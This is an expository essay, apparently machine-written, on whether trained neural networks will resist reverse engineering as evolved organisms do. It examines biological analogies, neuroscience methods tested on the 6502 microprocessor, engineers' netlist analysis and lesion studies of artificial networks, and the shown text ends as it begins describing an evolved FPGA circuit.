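# Evolved biological systems as an analogy for the opacity of trained neural networks

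## The argument from biology and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic procedure called training. Engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain how the network writes a poem or reads an X-ray. Biologists face a similar difficulty with genomes, cells and brains, which have proved very hard to work out even though they evolved without a designer who wanted to keep their workings secret. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this similarity that trained networks will be opaque in the way living things are. Opacity here means the difficulty of explaining or predicting what a system does from a description of its parts. Reverse engineering is the attempt to overcome this difficulty by working out, from the finished system, what its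 parts do and how they together produce its behaviour.

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection rewards performance, meaning survival and reproduction. It does not reward organisms for being hard to understand.
2. Its products resist reverse engineering anyway.
3. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, also rewards performance only.
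4. So trained networks will resist reverse engineering too.

A search that rewards performance and gives no credit for being hard to understand is a non-adversarial optimization. Deliberate obfuscation is the opposite case, in which a programmer scrambles working code so that nobody else can follow it. Evolution has made stick insects hard for birds to see and helped some viruses escape the immune system. But it has never favored organisms for being hard for molecular biologists to understand, which is all the premise requires.

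These lines fall short of proof, since they depend on the claim that organisms are hard to understand because of the kind of search that produced them. Another possible reason is that organisms are physically hard to study. Cells are tiny and wet, they often die when someone opens them, and a biologist can record only a small share of what happens inside a living brain. If that is the reason, a network stored on a disk should be far easier to understand, because its owners can read, copy, run and edit every weight and every internal signal. This ability is called weight access, and much of the argument depends on how far it helps.

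### How natural selection and gradient descent change a system

A gene is a stretch of DNA. Most familiar genes carry instructions for building proteins, the large molecules that do most of a cell's chemical work. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, including long regions that code for no protein. Individuals differ because copying DNA introduces errors and sex reshuffles the resulting variants. In natural selection, individuals whose variants help them survive and breed in their surroundings leave more offspring, so those variants spread. The French geneticist François Jacob wrote in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) that selection not only removes harmful mutations but also, over millions of generations, combines mutations into patterns that work together. Selection does not depend on whether a gene's role is easy to describe.

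A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, if they add up to enough, sends one on. An artificial neuron is a piece of arithmetic loosely modelled on it. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the weights, and *b* is another number, also learned in training. A weight roughly corresponds to the strength of a connection between two nerve cells.

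Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss *L*. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, ∂*L*/∂*w*, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite its slope, *w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step, and then repeats the process with the next batch. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this to the political scientist Yascha Mounk as tuning trillions of knobs (*Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*). People understand the process that turns the knobs, but they do not know why the resulting machine can hold a conversation.

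In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compare natural selection with gradient descent. Both, they write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. But natural selection has to work through a genome of about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes, which then has to grow a brain, and it gains only a handful of bits of information per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, on every batch. Soares and Yudkowsky think this difference is large enough to warn readers against generic biological analogies, and that warning is also relevant to their own analogies.

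Writers also disagree about what in biology a trained network should be compared with. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), holds that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, which then runs within each lifetime. If so, the network's design and training code resemble the genome, and its weights resemble what an adult brain has learned. Others think learning within a lifetime plays a smaller part. The choice matters because biologists can already read an entire genome but not an entire human brain, so evidence about one may not hold for the other.

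### What "opaque" can mean

A system may be opaque because nobody has a list of its parts. Most brains are still opaque for this reason, since there is no complete record of which cell connects to which, but a neural network whose weights are on disk never is.

A system may also be opaque because nobody knows what its parts do. A biologist can have the full sequence of a stretch of DNA without knowing its function. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. Knowing that a protein "may be implicated" in Parkinson's disease is much weaker knowledge, and they think most findings about the insides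 of AI systems are of this weaker kind.

Finally, a system may be opaque because nobody can predict its behaviour or rule a particular behaviour out. This can be so even when every part is fully understood. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, even though each instruction is plain. Jacob argued similarly that the properties of a living system can be explained by those of its components but not deduced from them. Conversely, some prediction is possible without knowing the parts, since farmers bred cattle with fair success long before anyone knew about DNA. Ruling a behaviour out is harder than predicting the usual one, because the claim must hold in every situation the system might meet, including those nobody has tried.

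A network can therefore be as opaque as a brain in the sense that its behaviour is as hard to predict, even if its parts are easier to list. Someone who wants to certify a system as safe cares most about ruling out behaviours, while someone who wants to learn how it does arithmetic may be content to know what some of the parts do.

Explanations also differ in kind. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register. At the level of the task, it adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the order of purchases should not affect the bill. At the level of the algorithm, it represents prices as decimal digits and adds them from the right, carrying where necessary. At the level of physical implementation, it does this with toothed wheels or transistors.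 The same algorithm can run on either, so an expert on the wheels may still not understand the algorithm.

Engineers know the physical implementation of a trained network completely, and they know its task in outline, since they wrote the formula for the loss. They mostly don't know its algorithm. The weights are, strictly speaking, an algorithm, because a computer follows them step by step, but a list of many billions of multiplications doesn't explain how the network handles words, rhymes or chess pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to explaining a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, in terms of quantum fields. Engineers understand a microprocessor at all three of Marr's levels, so it can be used to test whether the methods of neuroscience can recover the algorithm.

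### Who has used the comparison, and for what

The fullest list of parallels is Chris Olah's rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Olah, one of the first researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the systematic reverse engineering of neural networks, compares the network to something different in almost every parallel. Weights are like DNA when a network uses the same weights in many places, as a body with repeated segments uses the same genes. The network is like a brain when researchers find single artificial neurons resembling ones that neuroscientists had already found, and like an organism when they "dissect" it and find distinctive tissues. It is also like a transcription network, the web of genes that switch one another on and off. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things, is like a pleiotropic gene, which has several unrelated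 effects. The same internal features turn up in separately trained networks, much as bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately.

Nothing can be all of these at once, and Olah calls the list speculative and asks readers to take it with a big grain of salt. He treats biology as a source of methods and draws no pessimistic conclusion from the list. Biologists simplify transcription networks by looking for motifs, which are small recurring patterns of connection, and Olah reports that one such motif can simplify circuits in the early layers of a vision network by as much as fifty times. The methods do not transfer perfectly, because many of the classic ones assume that each element has few connections, while artificial neurons by default have very many. He also notes briefly that interpretability researchers have access to all the weights, while neuroscientists do not.

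Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the comparison from Olah, who says that such systems are grown more than they are built. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei likens training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. People choose the species, the water, the light and the trellis, but the exact form that results is hard to predict or explain. He comes close to stating the third premise when he writes that nothing in the way these models learn or run has been tuned to make them readable by people. He worries mainly that developers cannot predict harmful behaviours from the mechanism and so struggle to rule them out. But he evidently does not think that grown systems must stay opaque, since he was willing to bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced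 systems.

Language model researchers also draw comparisons to biology. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), compared the models to a tomato plant that a gardener has watered and weeded without any idea how it works. Josh Batson of Anthropic called his own research "very much a biological type of analysis", in remarks that Futurism quoted from *MIT Technology Review*.

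Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison to support a much darker conclusion, that nobody could safely control a superhuman AI made by present methods. Their chapter on the subject is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", as the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 2* confirms, and reviewers have retold its DNA comparison in two ways. Jakub Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares them to scientists, who know a great deal about cells and about genes for particular traits but could hardly predict a person's conduct from the letters of their DNA, and adds that engineers know even less about weights. The version with scientists is a much better argument because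 they have read every letter and still cannot predict the behaviour, and engineers with full access to the weights are in the same position. The parents' ignorance shows little, since they have never looked at the sequence.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that biologists know more about biology than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though biologists cannot read out the position of every atom at will. Access alone has therefore not been enough for understanding AI. The two concede that biochemistry and neuroscience are much older and have received far more money. This weakens the comparison a good deal, because a young field's lag behind older ones is weak evidence about what full access will eventually yield.

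Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and introduce clever test cases. His argument is about whether an AI would come to want what its makers intended, but it also applies to reverse engineering, since developers can save copies of a network throughout its training and compare them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts the distinction between grown and crafted systems but uses it against the book. It argues that if living organisms are so complex that no one will ever fully understand them, a superhuman AI will not master them either, which undermines the book's scenarios of AI-designed life forms.

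That reply depends on a strong reading of the second premise, in which organisms "resist" reverse engineering because they can never be understood. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) reports that gene control is proving so complex that some biologists doubt whether humans will ever fully explain it. On a weaker reading, organisms are only slow and expensive to understand, which hardly anyone would deny and which is compatible with Amodei's optimism.

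### Tangles or separable parts

One classic paper gives reasons to expect a blind search to produce a mess, and another gives reasons to expect a tidy structure. The first, by Jacob, compares natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of whatever is lying about. An engineer, by contrast, works to a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and a good one gets near the best that the technology of the time allows. The lungs of land animals, for example, began as pouches in the gullet of fish that swallowed air in stagnant pools. In the human brain, a large new cortex sits on top of older structures that it only partly controls, an arrangement Jacob likened to a jet engine on a horse cart.

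Jacob's molecular examples bear most directly on reverse engineering. Blood clotting, inflammation and the complement system, a part of the immune defences, each depend on a chain of about ten proteins, in which one protein activates the next by cutting it. A fragment released in one chain can become an active element in another, or have a role in a quite different process, so anyone who studied clotting on its own would miss part of what its proteins do. For the same reason, Jacob thought, a biologist generally cannot even guess at the nature of such molecules in advance, and has to detect, purify and analyse them one at a time.

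The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems that evolve tend to be hierarchies of parts within parts, because hierarchical systems arise much faster than others. He made the case with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. When the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

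Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each piece added. Tempus finishes a watch with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million attempts. Hora finishes a unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten. Hora has 111 units to complete for each watch, but an interruption costs him about 5 pieces' worth of work, against about 100 for Tempus. Simon combined these figures to estimate how many times longer Tempus takes:

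(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99¹⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 4,000

He warned against taking the number seriously for biology, but he kept the lesson that the time needed to evolve a complex form depends critically on the number of stable intermediate forms. With stable units of about *s* parts at every level, the time to evolve a system of *n* parts grows only with the number of levels, log*ₛ n*.

A hierarchy helps the investigator only if its parts are fairly independent. *Complex systems* (2011) explains that Simon called a system decomposable if its behaviour is just the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts. Few interesting systems meet this definition. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts interact, but weakly. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* recounts Simon's example of heat moving between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. Over a short time, each room behaves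 almost independently of the others, and over a long time it depends on them only in aggregate. An investigator can then study one part without tracing all its interactions with the rest. Engineers would call such a system modular. Modularity would help reverse engineering, since a search would produce comprehensible parts without selecting for them.

Jacob and Simon can both be right about the same organism. Clotting is a recognisable system with its own short list of proteins, as Simon would expect, but its fragments also act elsewhere, as Jacob observed. Whether a person can analyse the system part by part depends on how strong the links between parts are compared with the links within them, which has to be measured case by case.

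Simon's and Jacob's arguments do not transfer directly to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and a partly trained network keeps its weights when training is interrupted, so there is no obvious equivalent to the penalty that ruined Tempus, whose unfinished watches fell apart whenever he stopped work. Training usually starts from random numbers rather than from an existing structure, such as the fish esophagus in Jacob's account of the lung, although each step does begin from the weights the previous step left. Jacob himself thought that attempts to explain every kind of change, from the cosmological to the cultural, by a mechanism like natural selection were bound to fail, because different rules apply at each level.

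## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Organisms may be opaque partly because biologists' methods are bad at explaining complicated machinery, however it was produced. One way to check is to try those methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

Yuri Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, did so as a thought experiment. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and worried that his field seemed to understand less the more it published. So he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell has molecules. The biologists obtain a large supply of identical working radios, open them and classify the parts by shape, colour and number of legs. Then they remove parts one at a time, or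 shoot at the radios with metal particles and see which hits stop the music. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long extendable rod and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and shows that the radio can play without the rod. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (An engineer would presumably see two aerials and a waveband switch.)

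The biologists' findings are all correct, and they are enough to repair the radio if one part is visibly burnt. They do not help if several parts are out of tune, because a mistuned part looks the same and has the same connections. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman would succeed because engineers share a standard, quantitative way of drawing circuits, which lets them recognize familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. He dismissed the objection that cells are too complex for this approach. A method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one, and an engineer could easily understand the inside of the radio that overwhelmed a biologist.

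*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) rewrote the story for neuroscience. One researcher puts a cap of electrodes on a computer's motherboard and finds more high-frequency activity at the disk controller whenever the computer reads from the disk. An imaging group builds a heat camera and maps networks of components that warm up together, including one that is active when the computer is idle, because the machine is moving data between memory and disk and checking its own temperature. By comparing 25 healthy computers with 25 faulty ones, the group learns to diagnose a broken disk controller. A specialist with a fine electrode finds a spot in the processor that responds to certain numbers and declares it a number area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Brown grants that such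 findings can be useful, but nobody could build a computer from them. He thought neuroscience lacked a shared theory of mechanism that researchers could use to interpret their measurements.

Lazebnik and Brown invented their results, so they could make the methods fail however they liked. A real experiment followed in 2017.

### The chip, and what a correct account of it looks like

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502. Nearly identical versions of this chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the packaging of several of these chips in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires with software and by hand. This gave them a netlist, a complete list of the circuit's components and the connections between them.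 It contained 3,510 transistors, which act as switches because the voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two.

The netlist was so accurate that a simulation built from it could run old video games. The simulation generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, a record of every transistor's state and every wire's voltage that is far more complete than any recording of a brain. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the two researchers simulated ten seconds of each one starting up.

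Engineers know what a correct account of this chip contains. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. To carry out an addition, for instance, the decoder switches on the arithmetic logic unit, which takes numbers from registers (small stores of eight binary digits each) and puts the result back. Inside the arithmetic logic unit is an eight-digit adder, which consists of one-digit adders in a row. Each of these takes two binary digits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to its right. It produces a sum digit *s* and a new carry *c*′:

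*s* = *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *c*

*c*′ = *ab* + *bc* + *ca*

Here *ab* means "*a* and *b*", + means "or", and ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. So the carry is 1 whenever at least two of the three inputs are 1. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *c* is 0, the sum digit is 0 and the carry is 1, because one plus one is 10 in binary. A few transistors make up each logic gate, the smallest unit that computes an "and" or an "or", and a few gates make up the adder.

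Someone who knows this can say what a given transistor is for and predict what happens if it breaks, without referring to Donkey Kong. For example, if a fault holds one carry at 0, every program that needs that carry will get its sums wrong, whether it is a game or payroll software.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) turns this kind of knowledge into a formal test. Under its definition, people have reverse engineered a circuit if they can give a short summary of it that is enough to work out the smallest set of changes that would produce some other desired behavior. A full simulation fails the test because it is too long, and replacing the whole circuit fails because it is not a small change. Gurushankar and Grover prove, under certain assumptions, that no algorithm can pass the test for every possible circuit, using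 a theorem closely related to Turing's result on the halting problem. They also pass the test on several simple circuits. The proof applies equally to designed and evolved circuits, so it gives no special support to the argument from biology.

### What the methods found

Jonas and Kording had already tried one method on the chip in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). Their algorithm sorts components into types by their position and wiring, and they ran it on the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. One type contained transistors that store a digital state, two others contained mostly inverters (gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse), and another contained the transistors that control whether a register reads from or writes to a shared data line. The 2014 paper presented these as types that a computer architect would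 recognise. By 2017 they considered the result only "superficially impressive", since the chip has one physical kind of transistor and the types do not reveal how it processes information. This seems slightly harsh, because knowing which parts store and which parts transmit is a real start. But the algorithm only produced the groups. The researchers learned what the groups were for from the chip's original schematics, which have no equivalent for a brain.

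*Lesions.* Jonas and Kording then broke each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and counted a game as lost if it never drew its first frame. Breaking any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while breaking any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (The published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors needed for just one game do simple jobs, such as helping to add, and they matter to that game because its start-up code happens to depend on those jobs. A neuroscientist who found such a pattern in an animal might well conclude instead that some cells were dedicated to Donkey Kong. The classification would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

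A tuning curve plots how often a neuron fires against a feature of the outside world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a firing, and plotted the firing rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had most recently displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses. The researchers knew that the five they chose as examples had no direct role in setting brightness. They suspected that firing rate and brightness were correlated only because the games go through stages that differ both in what is on the screen and in what the processor is doing.

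*Correlations.* They compared the firing of 64 transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but the patterns across all 64 were very different from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The transistors interact in a very simple way and still produce remarkably similar statistics, so such statistics are evidently weak evidence of how the parts interact.

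*Local field potentials* are electrical signals that sum the activity of many neurons near an electrode. For the chip, Jonas and Kording used the total amount of switching in a region, smoothed over space and time. Different regions showed different rhythms, and slow rhythms were stronger than fast ones in roughly the same mathematical proportion as in brains. Some neuroscientists take that proportion as a sign that the brain is poised at a critical point between order and disorder, but a processor is unlikely to be at such a point. Its rhythms were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks, so even people who know how a chip works could not easily predict its rhythms.

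*Granger causality.* A signal *X* "Granger-causes" a signal *Y* if the past of both predicts *Y* better than the past of *Y* alone. Neuroscientists use this test to infer which brain regions influence which. Applied to five regions of the chip, it correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. It also falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and when the chip ran Pitfall it missed the obvious influence of the accumulator on the other registers. The test did better than most of the other methods, but someone without the schematics could not have told its correct findings from the false one.

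*Dimensionality reduction* aims to describe thousands of signals as mixtures of a few underlying ones. Jonas and Kording's method approximated *X*, a table of every transistor's activity over time, as *WH*, the product of two much smaller tables of non-negative numbers. With six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock, and another closely matched the signal that indicates whether the processor is reading from or writing to memory. Both are real and important, but learning that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds. Jonas and Kording also helped the method by choosing six because it gave the most interpretable results, and by comparing the outcome with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

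These results should worry neuroscientists because most of them closely resemble published findings about brains, and nobody would have had a reason to doubt them without independent knowledge of the chip.

### How engineers read a netlist

Engineers who check chips for stolen designs or sabotage start from the same kind of data and learn much more about the chip. *A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering* (2021) divides their work into two phases: obtaining the netlist and working out from it what the chip does. A researcher who has a neural network's weights is in the position of an engineer starting the second phase.

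*Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that automates a large part of this second phase. The program starts from a list of logic gates with no names and no marked boundaries between modules. For each gate, it lists the sets of up to six earlier signals that completely determine the gate's output, and works out the logical function from each set to the output. It then compares each function with a library of known functions, ignoring the order of the inputs. A match with *ab* + *bc* + *ca* is probably the carry of a one-digit adder, and a chain of these carries, each feeding the next, is probably a larger adder. In one test design, a unit for arithmetic with fractional numbers, the program found 37 adders and subtractors in this way.

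It finds counters in two steps. First, it looks for one-digit memories wired so that each depends on all the lower ones, which suggests that they may form a counter. It then tests this with a logic solver, which checks whether each digit flips exactly when all the lower digits are 1, as in binary counting. None of the neuroscience methods had an equivalent of the solver.

Across eight designs, the program assigned between 45 and 93 percent of the gates to a known kind of module. On a much larger chip with over 375,000 elements, the researchers first removed redundant ones, which more than halved the number, and the program then covered 68 percent of the remaining gates. It did worst on irregular control logic, which determines when each operation happens and has little repeated structure to match. The program also started with an easier problem than Jonas and Kording did, because somebody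 had already grouped the transistors into gates. The search sometimes required prior information about the target, too. To find the arithmetic logic unit of an 8051, another old processor, the researchers used its published instruction set to learn which operations the unit had to perform, then searched for a module that performed them.

Subramanyan and colleagues also planted a kill switch in the 8051 design. If the chip receives the same "exclusive or" instruction five times in a row, its arithmetic logic unit starts sending only zeros to the accumulator. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to trigger this. But the program reported an extra counter and a module able to blank the output, and they argue that these would have led an analyst to the sabotage. They worked through the analyst's steps themselves rather than giving the chip to someone who knew nothing about the switch, so the demonstration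 is incomplete. It still illustrates how knowing a mechanism can reveal behaviour that nobody has observed.

Chip designers often scramble their circuits to prevent reverse engineering. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, nevertheless hold that reverse engineering always succeeds given enough resources, and that the open question is how much time and money it takes. Analysts still have to make sense of what their software finds, and they get better at it with each scrambling trick they break. If this is right, obfuscation adds to the time and money needed to understand a circuit but doesn't make it permanently opaque. We therefore can't infer much about how hard a system will be to understand from the absence of obfuscation alone. It may matter more whether the investigators have a library of parts that the system is likely to contain.

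### What caused the failure

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, draws a very pessimistic conclusion from the chip experiment. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 50 million for every transistor in the 6502. He argues that if researchers cannot interpret the smaller system even with complete knowledge of it, greater complexity cannot help. But people can interpret the 6502. Undergraduates learn how processors of this kind work, and only a particular set of methods failed on the chip. Seol himself goes on to say that what was missing was a theory of which structures do which jobs, and researchers can develop one.

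The experiment is nonetheless useful for testing the argument from biology, because it rules out both explanations that the argument has to choose between. The methods failed even though a small team designed the chip over a few years and the researchers could record and alter everything, so neither blind search nor poor access can explain the failure. The remaining explanations are the methods themselves and the behaviours they were applied to. Some of the opacity of brains might therefore also come from the methods, in which case the second premise, that evolved systems resist reverse engineering, would partly reflect the limits of biologists' methods.

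Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their choice of behaviours was partly responsible for the poor results. Starting a video game uses many parts of the chip at once, so researchers can learn very little about any one part from a lesion. If the chip had only repeated a single sum, breaking its transistors would have made the adder much easier to identify. They could in principle have written such a program, but chose not to because neuroscientists cannot make an animal use just one part of its brain. People who study a trained network are in a better position because they can give it any input as often as they like, although it may still use many of its parts for even the simplest input.

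Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that the study left out direct stimulation, in which a researcher drives one part and watches how its neighbours respond. Benster argues that varying the voltages on one transistor would soon reveal how it works, and that doing the same with a handful would reveal the gates, then the adders and larger modules, and eventually the whole hierarchy. The objection is fair, because neuroscientists do stimulate small groups of neurons, so the study did not test all their methods. But the step from gates to adders is easy mainly for someone who expects to find adders. Benster also doubts that the brain has such a hierarchy of modules.

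He also thinks lesions may be more informative in brains than in chips. Breaking a transistor tends to either crash the game or do nothing, whereas damaging neurons more often changes behaviour slightly. He describes experiments on zebrafish larvae in which researchers destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity was related to swimming. Some results were as expected, but destroying an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. So lesions in brains can have subtler effects, but these are not obviously easier to interpret.

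Blanco-Suárez (2017), in *Are computers like brains*, objects more broadly. She doubts that the study either confirms or refutes the value of neuroscience's methods, and takes it as further evidence that brains are not computers and that neuroscience needs a better metaphor. A method could fail on a chip and succeed on a brain if it relied on a property that only brains have. For instance, a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip. But nobody has identified a property that would make all of these methods work on brains, and several of them, including Granger causality, are general statistical tools that don't depend on anything specific to brains. The critics have shown that the chip is an imperfect test, as Jonas and Kording had said themselves, but not that the methods would succeed on a better one.

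It is harder to draw conclusions about biology from the engineers' success than from the neuroscientists' failure. Subramanyan and colleagues could search for adders because people design chips out of standard parts, which they reuse thousands of times and describe in textbooks. No such descriptions existed before evolution produced the brain or gradient descent trained a language model. Researchers might be able to compile them afterwards if these systems also reuse parts, and biologists are attempting this when they search for recurring motifs in gene networks. Studying the 6502 cannot show whether brains and language models reuse parts, because the chip's designers chose to reuse them.

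### Artificial networks as a better test

Jonas and Kording mentioned artificial neural networks only briefly. They suggested that if the brain learns by anything like gradient descent, the difficulty of understanding trained networks is a reason to expect the brain to be hard to understand too. Most writers in this debate argue in the opposite direction, from biological systems to trained networks.

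Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing these methods on artificial neural networks instead of the chip. The networks are as open to inspection as the simulated 6502, and they are more like brains, because each unit combines signals from many others and no designer sets the connections. Most artificial networks have no random noise and nothing like a local field potential, so methods that study these would need specially adapted networks. Other tools, such as tuning curves and dimensionality reduction, can be used without adapting the networks.

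Unlike the chip, a trained network has no known correct answer, which Lindsay considers a benefit. Researchers who know the answer may believe a method led them to it when they were guided by what they already knew, as may have happened when Jonas and Kording labelled their transistor types. She would make researchers use a result to predict the outcome of a new experiment instead of comparing it with the answer. Her four grades, from lowest to highest, are for methods that give nothing anyone can interpret, those that give some intuition but suggest no experiment, those that suggest an experiment, and those whose prediction the experiment confirms.

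Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. Suppose a method separates the network's activity into components related to the digit and components related to the noise. That result alone does not earn the top grade. If the separation is right, rebuilding the activity without the noise components should make the network better at recognising digits, and a researcher can test this. Lindsay also wants researchers to decide beforehand which methods and networks they will test, and to publish failures as well as successes, since otherwise a method can look good because its failures go unreported. A related check in AI research is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing for the method to find.

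Lindsay cites several earlier studies of this kind, in which the strength of a single artificial neuron's tuning was a poor guide to its importance to the task, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. A few months after her proposal appeared, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) responded to the microprocessor experiment with a much more thorough test of lesions, in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They used a small network that played Space Invaders, one of the chip's three games. They produced it with an algorithm modelled on evolution, which changed the wiring as well as the weights. The network played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human.

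When they silenced the neurons one at a time, neuron 0 seemed almost irrelevant. When they cut the connections one at a time, the most important one was a loop from neuron 0 back to itself. These results seem to contradict each other, because silencing the neuron removes the loop as well as the neuron's ten other connections. A possible explanation is that neuron 0 sends misleading signals to the rest of the network when it loses its loop, but sends none when it is silenced. Either way, a researcher who had only silenced neurons would have dismissed the most important one.

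To resolve this, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. Take the network's parts in a random order, remove them one by one, and note how much the score changes when a given part goes. The part's Shapley value is the average of that change over many orders:

value of part *i* = average of [score with *i* present − score with *i* removed]

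Because the other missing parts vary with the order of removal, the average includes effects that appear only when several parts fail together. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential in the network. Nearly all its influence came from the loop, so the results for neurons and connections now agreed. The method also found pairs of parts where damaging the second restored behaviour disrupted by damage to the first, which neuroscientists have also seen in injured brains.

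This improves on single lesions, but it depends on damaging and restoring the same network thousands of times, which no animal would survive. It also still ranks parts by importance without explaining what they compute. To find that out, the researchers had to examine the connections, where they traced the most critical contributions to two neurons that inhibit themselves and each other. A network of *N* parts has 2ᴺ possible combinations of lesions, so even for this small network they sampled 1,000 orders instead of trying them all. Nobody could treat each weight of a large language model as a separate part in this way.

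## An electronic circuit designed by artificial evolution

The network that played Space Invaders existed only as numbers in a computer, so nothing outside those numbers could affect how it worked. Adrian Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a similar search on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The search rewarded only performance. Thompson had the complete file specifying the resulting circuit, which has just 32 working cells, but its analysts still could not fully explain it.

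### The chip, the task and the search

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit the user can change by writing new bits to its memory. Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours and can compute any logical function of two of them, as well as some functions of three. In each direction, it sends out either its own result or a neighbour's signal unchanged. No setting of the bits can damage the chip, so a program can safely try configurations at random. Thompson used only a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits, which he called the genotype, specified the whole circuit.

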